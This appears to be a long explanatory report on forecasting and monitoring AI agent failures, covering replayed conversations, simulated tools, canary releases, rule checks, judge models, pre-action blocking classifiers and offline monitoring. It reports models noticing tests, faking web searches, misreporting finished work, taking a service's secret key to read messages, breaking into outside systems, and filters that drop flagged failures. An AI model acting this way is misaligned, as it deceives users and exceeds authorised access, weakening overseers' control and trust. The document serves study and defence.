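When Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, evaluated GPT-6 Astra, the model mentioned being tested in 41% of samples at one high reasoning setting. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports Apollo's view that, given this awareness and the short testing period, the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model in either direction. More realistic tests can reduce models' suspicion that they are being tested but may not remove it. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) notes that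 some dangerous tasks are so unlike models' present work that a model could reasonably suspect a test however realistic the details are.

### Replaying past conversations

OpenAI's *deployment simulation*, published in June 2026, tests a new model on conversations that users had with an older one. It has five steps:

1. Researchers take a random sample of recent conversations, strip out identifying details, and cut each one off after a user's message. This removes the old model's reply and everything after it.
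2. The new model, called the candidate, writes its own reply to that message.
3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. An AI grader with fixed instructions checks every reply for each known kind of misbehaviour. The share of replies it flags is the forecast for real use.
5. After release, the same grader checks real conversations with the new model, and the researchers compare the results with the forecasts.

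If the shop replayed 10,000 past messages and the new refund agent promised a forbidden refund in 12 of its replies, the shop would forecast that 0.12% of replies in real use would make the same mistake. The shop wouldn't have to invent test messages, and the proportions involving gift cards, foreign currencies and angry customers would match recent use.

Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering four models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. They tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven concerned harmful content, such as harassment, and most of the other nine were forms of deception, such as inventing a tool's results or falsely claiming to have finished a task.

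The sample left out business customers, developers, users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve models, and all conversations with attached files. A replay of the sample can therefore miss partial failures that affect only those users or conversations. For example, if an agent misread only photographs of receipts, a replay without attachments could not reveal it.

### How accurate the forecasts were

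OpenAI registered its forecasts for GPT-5.4 on March 6, 2026, before the model's release. The researchers then improved the simulation and filed revised forecasts on April 20. The model was already in use by then, but the researchers did not look at the real rates until the next day.

In the best-known result, the simulation correctly predicted whether a rate would rise or fall in 12 of 13 cases (92%), compared with 7 (54%) for the baseline, which used challenging prompts. The cases come from three model launches, not GPT-5.4 alone, and include only harmful-content categories whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Three of the baseline's six errors concerned extremism, where every model had a perfect score on the challenging prompts, so the baseline predicted no change. With smaller changes included, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the baseline in 16.

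A simpler forecast is that the new model will misbehave as often as the old one. For GPT-5.4, the simulation beat this forecast in 11 of 20 categories and was no better on average. Among the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation was closer in eight. Large changes matter most to a developer deciding whether to release a model, but the developer does not know in advance which rates will change.

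OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median forecast error of a factor of 1.5. If the real rate is 10 in 100,000, that means a forecast of about 15 or 7. The worst errors were roughly ten times larger.

GPT-5.1 sometimes used its web browser tool to do arithmetic while acting as if it had searched the web, a behaviour called "calculator hacking". OpenAI discovered this only after release, but the researchers' automated audit found it when they later simulated GPT-5.1's deployment, so the audit could have caught it before release. However, this is the only new kind of misbehaviour that OpenAI knows of in the ChatGPT traffic it studied, and it was fairly common, so the result is only weak evidence of how well the audit would find rarer kinds.

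The forecast of the same behaviour in GPT-5.4 was badly wrong. The simulation predicted that the rate would fall from the previous model's 11 per 100,000 replies to 1.7, but it rose to 35.2, 21 times the forecast.

To find the source of such errors, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations. Any difference from its real rates then had to come from the simulation or from chance, not from a change in what users asked. Poor reproduction of the live service explained most of the largest errors. Without it, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the reproduction was poor mainly because they generated the replies with different software from the live service.

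OpenAI has since improved the simulation. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.2 when GPT-5.5 replayed its own conversations. But the changes were so large that OpenAI could not fairly compare its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 with what happened after release. A developer that wants to track its forecasting accuracy therefore has to keep the old measuring procedure alongside the new one.

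### What sets the limit of 1 in 200,000

OpenAI says its experiments could not be expected to measure behaviours that occur in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. It does not explain this figure, which probably comes from the sample size. The researchers had about 200,000 conversations for each of the three older models and 700,000 for GPT-5.4, and they graded one reply per conversation.

By the rule of three, a sample of 200,000 gives a 95% chance of seeing a behaviour at least once only if its rate is at least about 1 in 67,000. At a rate of 1 in 200,000, the chance is 63%. Estimating the rate with a relative standard error of 20% requires about 25 occurrences, which is the number expected in this sample at a rate of 1 in 8,000.

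A larger sample would lower these limits, but only if the grader's false alarms were rarer than the failures or a person checked every flag. Williams and colleagues suggest that future versions could detect rarer failures by oversampling risky conversations, a form of importance sampling.

Smaller businesses have fewer past cases to replay. A shop that handles 3,000 refunds a week has about 156,000 after a year. Replaying each of them once would give a 95% chance of exposing a failure that occurs in 1 in 52,000 refunds.

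### A version for outsiders

Researchers outside OpenAI cannot replay its private conversations. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) tests a public substitute called WildChat, which contains a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. WildChat users got free access to older OpenAI models in return for letting researchers publish their chats. Sheahan and Carroll, who also worked on the main study, replayed about 100,000 of these conversations with newer models.

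The forecasts were less accurate with WildChat but still useful. Williams and colleagues report an average error of a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 with recent private conversations. Forecasts from WildChat also correctly picked which of two models would misbehave less in 64% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%. Calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 appeared in the WildChat tests at about the real rate, although the original conversations took place long before that model existed.

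With WildChat, Sheahan and Carroll found errors about 37 times as large for six categories of agent-related failure, including lying about tools and misreporting finished work, as for the other categories. About two-thirds of the WildChat conversations in the sample have no more than two user messages, and 3% consist of a single greeting.

Outsiders also have no private traffic to check their forecasts against after release. OpenAI could measure the accuracy of forecasts based on WildChat only because it had that traffic, and only for its own models. Such forecasts may be less accurate for other companies' models, whose users may ask for different things.

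### Coding agents with simulated tools

Replaying an agent's work is harder because its tools can have real effects. If the shop replayed old orders with a working payment service, the new agent would send real money. If it disconnected the service, the agent would get errors that never occurred in the original run.

OpenAI's solution is to have another model simulate the tools. When the agent tries to read a file or run a command, this simulator supplies the reply. The researchers tried it on about 120,000 trajectories from employees who used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The simulator could consult the original trajectory, a copy of the code as it was at the time, a database of earlier tool calls and results, and read-only versions of network services. It could also run commands in the copied code.

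The researchers then showed a separate model the real and simulated continuations of each task and had it guess which was real. It chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of these aids, and 49.5% of the time when the simulator had all of them. A rate of 50% would mean the model could not tell them apart. The researchers had adjusted the simulator's instructions over eight rounds to raise this rate, while also strengthening the guessing model.

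Before releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, OpenAI replayed 54,218 internal coding tasks with it and with the older GPT-5.6 Sol. A monitor flagged severe misbehaviour in 34 of Astra's runs and 73 of Sol's, according to OpenAI's system card. In one example, an employee asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and Astra took a secret key from a running service and used it to read messages without asking for permission. Astra had fewer flags overall than Sol, but more for searching for credentials.

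The replay looked less real this time. The simulated continuation won only 42.6% of comparisons, and Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of runs, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic, which is an imperfect comparison because that traffic came from several models. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model had shown this awareness, Astra still received about 57% fewer severe flags. The replay is therefore fairly good evidence that Astra misbehaves less than Sol on this kind of work, but weaker evidence of how often Astra will misbehave in real use.

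### Why one reply says little about a long run

In these studies, the candidate model writes only the last turn of a conversation. Everything before it comes from the older model, including any good decisions that kept the task on course.

Suppose a customer returns twelve items in one conversation, and the new refund agent tends to record the wrong price for one of the early items. The mistake does no harm until the agent adds up the total at the end. If a replay starts just before that step, the new agent receives the old agent's correct prices and gets the total right. Gradual failures within a run often develop this way, and replaying only the last turn hides them.

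Small risks also add up over a run. If an agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a harmful action at each step, and the steps are independent, about 4.9% of 50-step runs will contain a harmful action. A tester who replays a single step of each run will see one in 0.1% of runs.

Williams and colleagues simulated several turns in preliminary experiments and found no meaningful improvement in their forecasts. Those forecasts concerned ChatGPT conversations, where a single reply can contain the whole failure. In the coding replays, the last turn could include many tool calls, so it covered more of the agent's work. Replaying a whole run would mean simulating everything after the customer's first message, including the customer's later replies. The simulation could drift further from what really happened as it continued.

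### Shadow runs

In a *shadow run*, the new version of an agent receives a copy of each live request, but customers see only the old version's answers. Unlike a replay of old conversations, a shadow run uses current requests and can run on the live servers at their normal load, so it can expose faults that appear only at busy times.

The new version must not be able to act, so the shop should withhold its permission to make payments, not just tell it not to pay. Anthropic's cybersecurity tests showed what can happen when an agent's instructions and its actual access differ. Once the new version requests a payment, the shop has to simulate the result, and the customer's next message will respond to the old version. So a shadow run, like a replay, is most realistic in its first steps.

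Comparing the two versions saves staff reading. If the versions take different actions on 2% of the shop's 3,000 weekly orders, staff need to read 60 pairs of runs instead of 3,000. The comparison will not reveal mistakes that both versions make, such as refunding gift cards in cash because the policy text they share doesn't forbid it. The shop also has to pay to run both versions.

### What a release to 1% of traffic can reveal

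A *canary release* gives the new version to a small share of users before everyone else. Unlike a shadow run, it tests the complete task, with real payments and customers who respond to what the new agent did.

Suppose a service handles a million runs a day and sends 1% of them, or 10,000, to a new version. The table shows what happens at two failure rates, assuming runs are independent and the service notices every failure.

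| | Failure rate of 1 in 1,000 | Failure rate of 1 in 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Average failures per day in the canary | 10 | 0.01 |
| Chance of at least one in a day | over 99.99% | 1% |
| Chance of at least one in a week | almost 100% | 7% |
| Time needed for a 95% chance | 7 hours | 300 days |
| Average failures per day after full release | 1,000 | 1 |

The canary works well for the more common failure. In the seven hours it takes to reach a 95% chance of seeing one, about three users experience the failure, compared with about 300 if everybody had received the new version at once. For the rarer failure, a week without seeing one is almost no evidence that the new version is free of it, because the canary would probably have missed it anyway. Raising the share to 10% for another week would give a 50% chance of seeing it. After full release, it would happen about once a day.

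The chance of catching a rare failure in a staged release depends on the number of runs, not the percentage of traffic. If a shop handles 3,000 refunds a week and sends 1% of them to the new version, that version handles 30 a week, and a failure that affects 1 in 1,000 refunds would take almost two years to reach a 95% chance of appearing. Sending 20% would shorten this to five weeks. A shadow run on all refunds would take one week and expose no customers to the new version, although it would miss failures that depend on real payments.

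Silent failures take longer to find. If the large service detects only a tenth of them, finding the 1 in 1,000 failure takes three days instead of seven hours. A small increase in a familiar failure is even harder to detect. If the old version fails in 1 run out of 1,000 and the new version doubles that rate, an alarm set to go off at 16 failures a day has an 84% chance of detecting the change in one day. The same alarm would go off on about 5% of days when the rate hasn't changed. If the rate rises by only 10%, a test with the same false-alarm rate needs about 640,000 canary runs, or 64 days, to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase.

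The choice of users also matters. A canary that runs on one type of server cannot reveal a fault on another, and Anthropic's canary releases did not catch its server faults in 2025. Random selection covers more slices, but a slice that makes up 1 in 100,000 runs has only about a 10% chance of appearing among 10,000. Volunteers are not a random sample, and they may use a model differently from the public. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that the company collected feedback from nearly 200 early-access partners before releasing the model.

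### Waiting before the next stage

A *waiting period* is the minimum time a new version spends at one stage before it reaches more users. Some failures take time to appear, however many runs the canary contains. The Claude Code bug that deleted the agent's reasoning appeared only after a session had been idle for an hour. A fault in the refund agent's monthly report cannot appear before the end of the month.

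Other failures happen immediately but take time to notice. If a refund normally takes five working days to arrive, a customer whose money was never sent has no reason to complain before then. A shop that expanded its canary after two days without complaints would not know whether refunds were missing. It should either check the payment records itself or wait at least five working days, plus the time customers usually take to notice and write in.

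The wait should also be long enough to cover normal changes in use. Williams and colleagues found that, for a typical category, the rate of misbehaviour varied more during one model's time in service than from one model to the next. Some of this variation came from changes to the model's instructions and other updates. Comparing one quiet day with last month's average could therefore mislead. The shop should run the old version beside the new one for at least a full week and compare them on the same days.

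Agents that work inside a company can cause harm before any public release, so developers have begun to stage internal use too. OpenAI required GPT-6 Astra to pass alignment tests before employees could use it, then restricted its use for an initial period before making it more widely available as a coding agent. OpenAI introduced these measures after its models broke into Hugging Face's systems during testing. It has not published how long the restricted period lasted or what would have extended it, so outsiders cannot calculate which failure rates that period could have revealed.

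## Monitoring individual runs

A failure that affects one run in a million would probably get through every test and release stage described so far, and someone then has to find it among all the other runs. Monitors that can help range from a one-line rule, which costs almost nothing to run, to a second AI model that reads the whole trajectory and may cost more to run than the agent itself.

Every monitor depends on good records. Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026) point out in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* that many failures are visible only in the trajectory. If the refund agent's log leaves out the payment service's replies, a monitor that reads the log can't tell whether the money was sent.

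### Why most alarms are false

Suppose an agent completes a million runs, of which 100 fail, and a monitor has 90% recall and a 1% false alarm rate. The monitor flags 90 of the failures and 9,999 of the 999,900 good runs. Its precision is therefore 0.9% (90 of 10,089 flagged runs). At five minutes per flagged run, a person would need about 840 hours to check them all.

For a failure rate π, recall R and false alarm rate F, the general formula is:

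precision = Rπ ÷ (Rπ + F(1 − π))

Precision reaches 50% when the monitor flags as many good runs as failures. Here that means 90 false alarms among 999,900 good runs, a false alarm rate of about 0.009%, or 1 in 11,110.

| False alarm rate | Good runs flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 8% |
| 0.009% | 90 | 50% |
| 0.001% | 10 | 90% |

Better recall barely improves precision. A monitor that caught all 100 failures, with the same 1% false alarm rate, would still have a precision of 1%. A very low false alarm rate is also hard to demonstrate. By the rule of three, showing that the rate is below 0.009% takes about 33,000 good runs without a false alarm.

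A team can instead pass the flagged runs to a slower, more careful check. If that check kept 90% of the real failures and only 1% of the false alarms, it would leave 81 failures and about 100 good runs, for a precision of 45%. This works only if the two checks make different mistakes.

### Fixed rules and completion checks

The easiest monitor to build and run is a fixed rule, which needs only a log and a person who anticipated the failure. The shop could flag any refund larger than the original payment, any order refunded twice and any run longer than 40 steps. A *completion check* is a rule that tests whether the agent finished its task.

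*Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026) tested several kinds of monitor on 2,823 runs. The agents used small Qwen and Llama models and Gemini 2.5 Flash, all much weaker than today's best models. They could fail by repeating themselves, setting off a series of tool errors, drifting from the goal, accepting corrupted content or making up a result. Dubey caused many of these failures deliberately, and so knew the step at which each of those began.

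Dubey also collected 30 runs without injecting anything, and 11 of them failed. In seven, the agent stopped early without raising an error, which Dubey calls a silent abort. Three runs contained a made-up count, and one mixed retrieved text with unsupported content. A five-line completion check flagged any run whose last step was empty or consisted only of a tool call. It caught all seven silent aborts and raised no false alarms in the 30 runs. But seven is a small sample, and a check that catches only 65% of silent aborts would still have a 5% chance of catching all seven.

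The check would miss an agent that stops early but ends with a polite message. A stricter rule could check that the agent took the actions the task requires. Advani found that agents in AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in simulated personal apps, sometimes looked up information, changed nothing and reported success. For tasks that require a change, a rule could flag every such run. But no rule can flag a failure nobody foresaw, such as the false tip sent to the Philadelphia police.

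### Recomputing results from tool outputs

A monitor can also redo part of the agent's work. For the refund agent, it could add up the prices of the returned items, subtract any fees and compare the total with the refund the agent announced. This check requires someone to write down how the answer follows from the tool results, which is easy for a refund but may be impossible for a research summary.

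Dubey built two checks. One recalculates the total from the tool results the agent received, and the other confirms that the agent made every required tool call. On one set of runs, the first check caught 60% of failures and the two together caught 96%. Neither flagged any of the 63 good runs. A statistical monitor caught 54% of failures on the same runs and flagged 11 of the good ones.

Dubey had designed the checks after studying failures in those runs, which made the test too easy. On 120 new runs, with the checks unchanged, recalculation alone caught 54% of failures and both checks together caught 93%. There were again no false alarms in 64 good runs.

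Zero false alarms in 127 good runs is consistent with a true rate of up to 2.4%, which would mean 24,000 false alarms in the million-run example. The true rate is probably much lower, because a correct total should match the recalculated one every time, but 127 runs are too few to confirm this. The evidence is stronger for a simpler check, which tests whether a reply has a form the tool can produce. It flagged none of 1,825 good runs, so its false alarm rate is probably below 0.16%. It caught 46% of the injected cases of corrupted content, nearly always within one step.

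Recomputing cannot expose a wrong value that looks normal. If the database lists a $60 pair of shoes at $80, the agent and the monitor will both arrive at $80. Dubey concludes that only an outside reference can reveal such errors. For the shop, that could be the record of what the customer paid.

### Statistical anomaly scores

When nobody can specify the right answer, a monitor can learn what good runs look like and flag unusual ones. This requires good runs to learn from but no examples of failures. Dubey's version turns each step into a few dozen numbers that describe its text, the model's confidence in its tokens, the tool called and any error. The monitor then predicts each step from the earlier ones and measures how far off the prediction was.

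After each step, the monitor adds the prediction error, minus a fixed allowance, to a running total that cannot fall below zero. The total soon falls back after one odd step, but a series of slightly odd steps eventually pushes it over the alarm threshold. Dubey sets the threshold so that the monitor flags a chosen share of good runs, usually 5%. The whole process takes less than a millisecond per step.

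The monitor worked best on failures that changed the agent's behaviour. Across nine sets of runs, it caught between 48% and 100% of injected loops, but at most 20% of cases in which the agent received the wrong document. An agent can behave normally after such an error. Adding measurements of the tool results' content raised detection of corrupted content from 28% to 59%.

The monitor also takes time to build up to an alarm, and many runs end soon after they go wrong. In AFTraj-2K, a collection of runs from other researchers, 61% of failed runs ended within three steps of going wrong. With the threshold set to allow false alarms on 5% of good runs, the monitor caught about 5% of the failures, no better than flagging runs at random.

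Changing the agent can make the monitor useless. A monitor trained on a Qwen agent's good runs flagged 75% of a Llama agent's good runs on the same tasks. Its *AUROC*, the chance that it gives a random failed run a higher score than a random good run, was 0.53 on the Llama agent, and guessing would give 0.5. The AUROC rose to 0.89 when the monitor was trained on the Llama agent's own good runs. A shop that switches to a new model would therefore have to collect good runs from that model before relying on such a monitor.

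The monitor also did worse on natural failures than on injected ones. On the 30 runs without injected failures, it caught one of the three made-up counts. Failed runs tended to score lower than good ones, with an AUROC of 0.31 to 0.42. Even after Dubey recalibrated the monitor on runs at the same temperature, it flagged 36% of good runs. Flagging runs at random at that rate would also catch about one failure in three.

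A likely reason is that an agent can make up a number without changing anything else about how it works. But three cases are too few to measure recall, since one catch out of three is consistent with a true recall anywhere from about 1% to 91%. Dubey planned a follow-up study that needed at least ten made-up results. Its 55 runs produced only two, so Dubey drew no conclusion about how well the monitor detects them.

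### A second model that reads the run

A second AI model, often called a judge, can look for failures that are hard to express as a rule or a number. It needs only a prompt and the trajectory, but having it read every step is expensive.

Dubey used 161 prompts to test a judge built on Gemini 2.5 Flash. It caught 55% of failures and wrongly flagged 5% of good cases. At those rates, it would flag about 52,000 runs in the million-run example, of which 55 would be real failures. The judge caught all 21 cases where the agent had drifted from its goal, but only 18% of those with corrupted content. The statistical monitor caught all the corrupted-content cases in the same data, so using both would catch more failures than either alone.

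Judges have particular trouble detecting when agents falsely report success. Advani tested five judge models with five prompting strategies on customer service runs, and no combination exceeded an AUROC of 0.65, even with the full task specification. The judges treated a confident closing message as evidence that the agent had done the work.

A much simpler classifier, based on how often words and phrases appear, reached 0.83 on tasks it had not seen. For the same number of flags, it found four to eight times as many false reports of success as the best judge. Unlike a judge, it must be trained on labelled examples, and Advani's included 616 false reports of success.

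The judges included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Their developers have since replaced both, and newer models may do better. But no judge can confirm a refund from a transcript that does not show whether the payment went through. Giving the judge read-only access to the payment records would probably help more than improving its prompt.

### Rolling back a flagged run

If a monitor flags a run before the agent delivers its answer, the software can return the agent to an earlier step and let it try again. Dubey tested this on 55 runs with wrong answers by restoring each conversation to the agent's last fact-gathering step and letting the agent continue, with or without a hint. Dubey repeated each experiment three times and averaged the results.

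| What the agent received | Runs that ended correctly |
|---|---|
| A new attempt with no hint (resampling) | 16% |
| The name of the check that failed | 45% |
| An instruction to check its work again | 36% |
| The check's detailed finding, with values | 36% |
| An instruction to use the calculator | 28% |

Resampling's 16% recovery rate measures how often a second attempt succeeds by luck. Naming the failed check nearly tripled that rate. It was the only approach that clearly beat resampling after Dubey corrected for making five comparisons, including one with an approach that recovered 21%. Giving the agent more information did not help, even though 26 of the 55 detailed findings included the correct total.

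Across all 120 runs in the experiment, naming the failed check raised the success rate from 52% to 73%. Doing so turned no correct answers into wrong ones, because the checks had not flagged any correct runs. A monitor with many false alarms would put correct answers at risk by making the agent redo them.

With only 55 runs, the true recovery rate could be anywhere from about 32% to 59%. Dubey's tasks also used simulated tools, and some failures can't be fixed by retrying. In a separate test of 25 runs with injected failures, retries fixed four of the five runs in which the agent had drifted from its goal, and none of the others. When a tool was broken, the retry got the same bad result.

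Rolling back a conversation does not reverse a payment, so the shop would have to run its checks after the refund agent calculates the amount but before it sends the money.

### How simple rules explain published accuracy

Some monitors try to detect whether a run failed, while others try to identify the step where it went wrong. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) shows that very simple rules can do surprisingly well at both.

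The detection experiment used 660 customer service runs by a small Llama model, only 64 of which succeeded. Counting the steps in each run gave an AUROC of 0.72, because failed runs tended to be longer, and transcript length gave 0.64. A detector that scores 0.70 may therefore have learned little more than to recognise long runs. Transcript length is also an unreliable sign of failure, since failed runs had longer transcripts on airline tasks but slightly shorter ones on retail tasks.

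The best single detector compared the model's internal activity at each step with its activity in successful runs. It scored 0.79, but only 0.62 on failures in which no tool had returned an error. Like activation steering, it requires access to the model's weights. A judge model that read the transcripts scored 0.43, no better than guessing.

The effect was stronger for naming the faulty step. Always naming the last step, without reading the run, gave the correct answer 67%, 88% and 96% of the time on three sets of failed runs. This beat every method Naagarajan and Streif tested on those sets, including a GPT-4o judge.

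The rule does well because of how the failures were labelled. Most of the agents failed by giving up rather than by taking a wrong action. Suppose the refund agent looks up an order and then tells the customer that a colleague will help, although it could have made the refund itself. No single step made the refund impossible, so by convention the label goes on the point where the agent gave up, which is usually the end of the run.

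Naagarajan and Streif replayed the runs to find failures with a decisive step, meaning the step after which the database could no longer reach the right final state. They stopped each run after every step in turn, applied the correct remaining actions and checked whether the database reached that state. Only 66 of 596 failures had a decisive step. The share was 36% for airline tasks and 2% for retail.

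On 38 failures with a confirmed decisive step, the best rule based only on position was right 44% of the time. Random guessing would be right 42.5% of the time, which is high because many of the runs were short. The rule's earlier success therefore came from the labelling convention. Thirty-eight failures are too few to show which methods are best at finding decisive steps.

Some published systems do much better than a rule based on position alone. Naagarajan and Streif compared the reported results of RAFFLES, AgenTracer-8B, CORRECT and CHIEF on Who&When, a benchmark of failed runs by teams of agents. An asterisk marks results that are not clearly better than the position rule.

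| Method | Algorithm-generated set (126 runs) | Hand-crafted set (58 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Best position rule | 15.9% | 12.1% |
| RAFFLES | 51.6% | 27.6% |
| AgenTracer-8B | 37.3%, or 42.9% if given the correct answer | 20.7%* |
| CORRECT | 38.1% | 17.2%* |
| CHIEF | not compared | 29.3% |
| Best method in the original benchmark paper | 25.4%* | 8.6%* |

These systems must be using the content of the runs, at least on the sets where they keep a clear advantage. But RAFFLES identifies the right step only about half the time on one set and just over a quarter of the time on the other. A developer could use its answer to decide where to start reading, but it isn't accurate enough to choose automatically which step to roll a run back to.

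When Naagarajan and Streif's detector combined internal activity with text and tool errors, it caught 63% of failures at a 10% false alarm rate. They calculated that its precision would fall to 25% if 5% of runs failed, and to 6% if 1% failed. They therefore advise using such a monitor to rank runs for human review, not to replace the review.

Ranking can save a lot of reading even when precision is low. At a stricter setting, the same detector catches 58% of failures with a 5% false alarm rate. Suppose those figures held for the shop and 30 of its 3,000 weekly refunds went wrong. Staff who read the 166 highest-ranked runs would find about 17 of the failures, whereas 166 random runs would contain fewer than two. Staff can also stop reading when they run out of time, without choosing an alarm threshold. They should still read some low-ranked runs to estimate what the monitor missed.

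### Blocking actions before they run

A review after the run is too late to stop an agent from deleting a database. Claude Code therefore has an "auto mode" in which a classifier checks risky actions before they run. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the classifier is tuned mainly to catch honest mistakes and "overeager" actions, in which the agent tries to help but exceeds what the user authorised. For example, a user asks the agent to cancel "my job", and the agent picks the job with the most similar name, which may belong to a colleague.

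Fixed rules let the agent read files and edit the current project without a check. For most other actions, a model makes a quick yes-or-no decision and reasons at greater length only if that decision is to block. The model is given the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations. Those explanations might lead it to classify a dangerous action as safe, as happened with the monitor that Anthropic tested on the Mythos 5 incident.

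Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 ordinary tool calls and 52 real overeager actions by its agents. The quick decision wrongly blocked 8.5% of the ordinary calls. The longer reasoning reduced this to 0.4%, but it also raised the share of overeager actions that got through from 6.6% to 17%. The 17% figure is based on only 52 examples, so the true share could be anywhere from about 8% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as approved by the user.

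Errors add up when a monitor checks every action. If false blocks were independent, a 0.4% rate would produce at least one in about a third of runs with 100 tool calls. This is tolerable because a block does not normally stop the run. The agent receives the reason and usually finds another way to proceed, and the software calls in a person only after three blocks in a row or 20 in total. The same rate would take up far more staff time if an employee had to deal with each false alarm.

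The classifier can catch more dangerous commands than a distracted person. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers were each asked to approve a clearly dangerous command during a coding session. The testers caught 13.6% of the commands, while the classifier blocked 89%. They may have been less careful than usual because they were not working on their own projects. Anthropic still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to live systems. In Anthropic's own work, the classifier has stopped Claude from killing processes across about 2,000 groups of running programs and from deleting training jobs in progress.

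The classifier that Anthropic added to its internal evaluations after the cybersecurity incidents checks for attempts to probe or leave the test environment and for unexpected internet access. If it finds either, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. It does not let the agent try another way, because a wrong guess could affect an outside organisation.

### Rates from offline monitoring

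Anthropic also uses *offline monitoring*, in which models review its staff's use of agents afterwards. This can reveal problems that earlier tests missed. Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview for 24 hours before employees could use it as an agent. According to the model's system card, published in April 2026, the most concerning behaviours appeared only later, during monitored internal use.

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) describes two monitors then in use. One, built on Claude Opus 4.6, read only the agent's responses, including its reasoning. The other also read the user's requests, for a sample of the traffic. Each flagged about 1% of the traffic it read, far too much for people to check. Further filters discarded common false alarms, removing 95% of the flags from the monitor that also read requests. AI-written summaries then helped researchers choose about 50 trajectories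 a week to read.

These filters also removed real failures. On two occasions, Mythos Preview accidentally deleted large numbers of jobs on Anthropic's computing cluster. A monitor flagged both incidents, but neither reached the researchers through this system, probably because the later filtering focused on other, more severe risks. Anthropic says it would have wanted to see them. A monitoring system can therefore have a low final false alarm rate and still discard real failures that it flagged earlier.

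The system card gives these rates for Mythos Preview and its earlier versions:

| Behaviour | Share of completions |
|---|---|
| Trying to get around a restriction to finish a task | Less than 0.01% |
| Starting another agent with looser permissions than the user probably intended | Less than 0.01% |
| Clearly dishonest behaviour | Less than 0.0002% |
| Unauthorised transfer of data | Less than 0.0002% |

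The clearly dishonest cases came from earlier versions, and Anthropic saw no clear instance in the final model. Anthropic says all four rates come from its "automated offline pipeline", so they count only behaviour that the monitoring recognised. If it recognised half of all cases, the true rates would be twice as high. In one test, the monitor that also read requests flagged five of seven real transcripts of reckless or risky behaviour. That result is consistent with a true recall between about 29% and 96%, a range too wide to help much in correcting the rates.

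The rates are also per *completion*, a single response from the model, and an agent's run can contain hundreds. If every run had 100 completions and each incident occurred in a different run, a rate of 0.01% of completions would affect 1% of runs. For the later Mythos 5.1, Anthropic again reported a rate below 0.01% of monitored completions for one group of unwanted actions. Both figures are upper limits and the monitoring may have changed in between, so they do not show whether the newer model misbehaves more or less often.

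## Detecting slow decline and faults confined to part of the traffic

A monitor that checks one run at a time can miss a decline that only a comparison would reveal. In a long run, it helps to compare the agent's current state with the original instruction. Comparing current results with earlier ones reveals a decline across weeks, and comparing one type of server with the others reveals a fault confined to that type.

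### Errors that build up within a run

An agent whose accuracy per step stays constant will still fail more often on longer tasks, because each step adds another chance of error. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) calculate in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that if each step succeeds with probability p and one mistake ruins the task, the success rate falls to s after ln s ÷ ln p steps. Half of all runs contain an error by step 69 at 99% accuracy per step, and by step 693 at 99.9%.

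The formula assumes that accuracy stays constant during the run. To test this, the researchers gave models a dictionary that assigned a number to each of 100 common words. On each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. Most of the seven models in the main experiment were nearly perfect on the first turn. Yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made an error in more than half of its runs within 15 turns, and accuracy on individual turns fell as the runs went on.

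The models' own mistakes caused part of the decline. Sinha and colleagues replaced the earlier answers in the conversation with answers containing a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. Accuracy fell as the share of errors rose, an effect they call *self-conditioning*. Models with over 200 billion parameters were almost perfect after a correct history, but got worse when the history contained errors. This is probably because developers train language models to continue text plausibly, and text with many mistakes is likely to be followed by more.

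Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer did not have this problem, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Showing a model only the last few turns also helped. That works for a running total, where only the latest value matters, but a refund agent that no longer sees the customer's first message may not know which items to refund. The researchers also read failed runs from three agent benchmarks and judged, subjectively, that 20% to 48% of the failures resembled self-conditioning.

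In 2026, newer models still damaged documents over long tasks, mostly through sudden drops in quality. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, had 19 models edit real documents from 52 fields, including accounting, cookery and music notation. They paired each edit with another that reversed it. For example, a model split a ledger into separate files by type of expense, then merged them again in date order. After each pair of edits, the document should have matched the original, so the researchers could measure damage without preparing correct answers.

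After 20 edits, the three best models (Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4) had lost or corrupted about 25% of the content on average. The average score declined smoothly, but about 80% of the loss in individual documents came from pairs of edits that each lowered the document's score by at least 10 points. GPT-5.4 had at least one such drop in 55% of its runs.

Short tests were a poor guide to long ones. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 scored almost the same after two edits (91.5% and 91.1%), but 48.3% and 64.1% after 20. The compounding formula can also be wrong. GPT-5.4 preserved 94.3% of the content through the first pair of edits, a rate that would leave about 56% after ten pairs, but 71.5% remained. Some documents are probably easy to edit and stay intact, while the vulnerable ones suffer most of their damage early.

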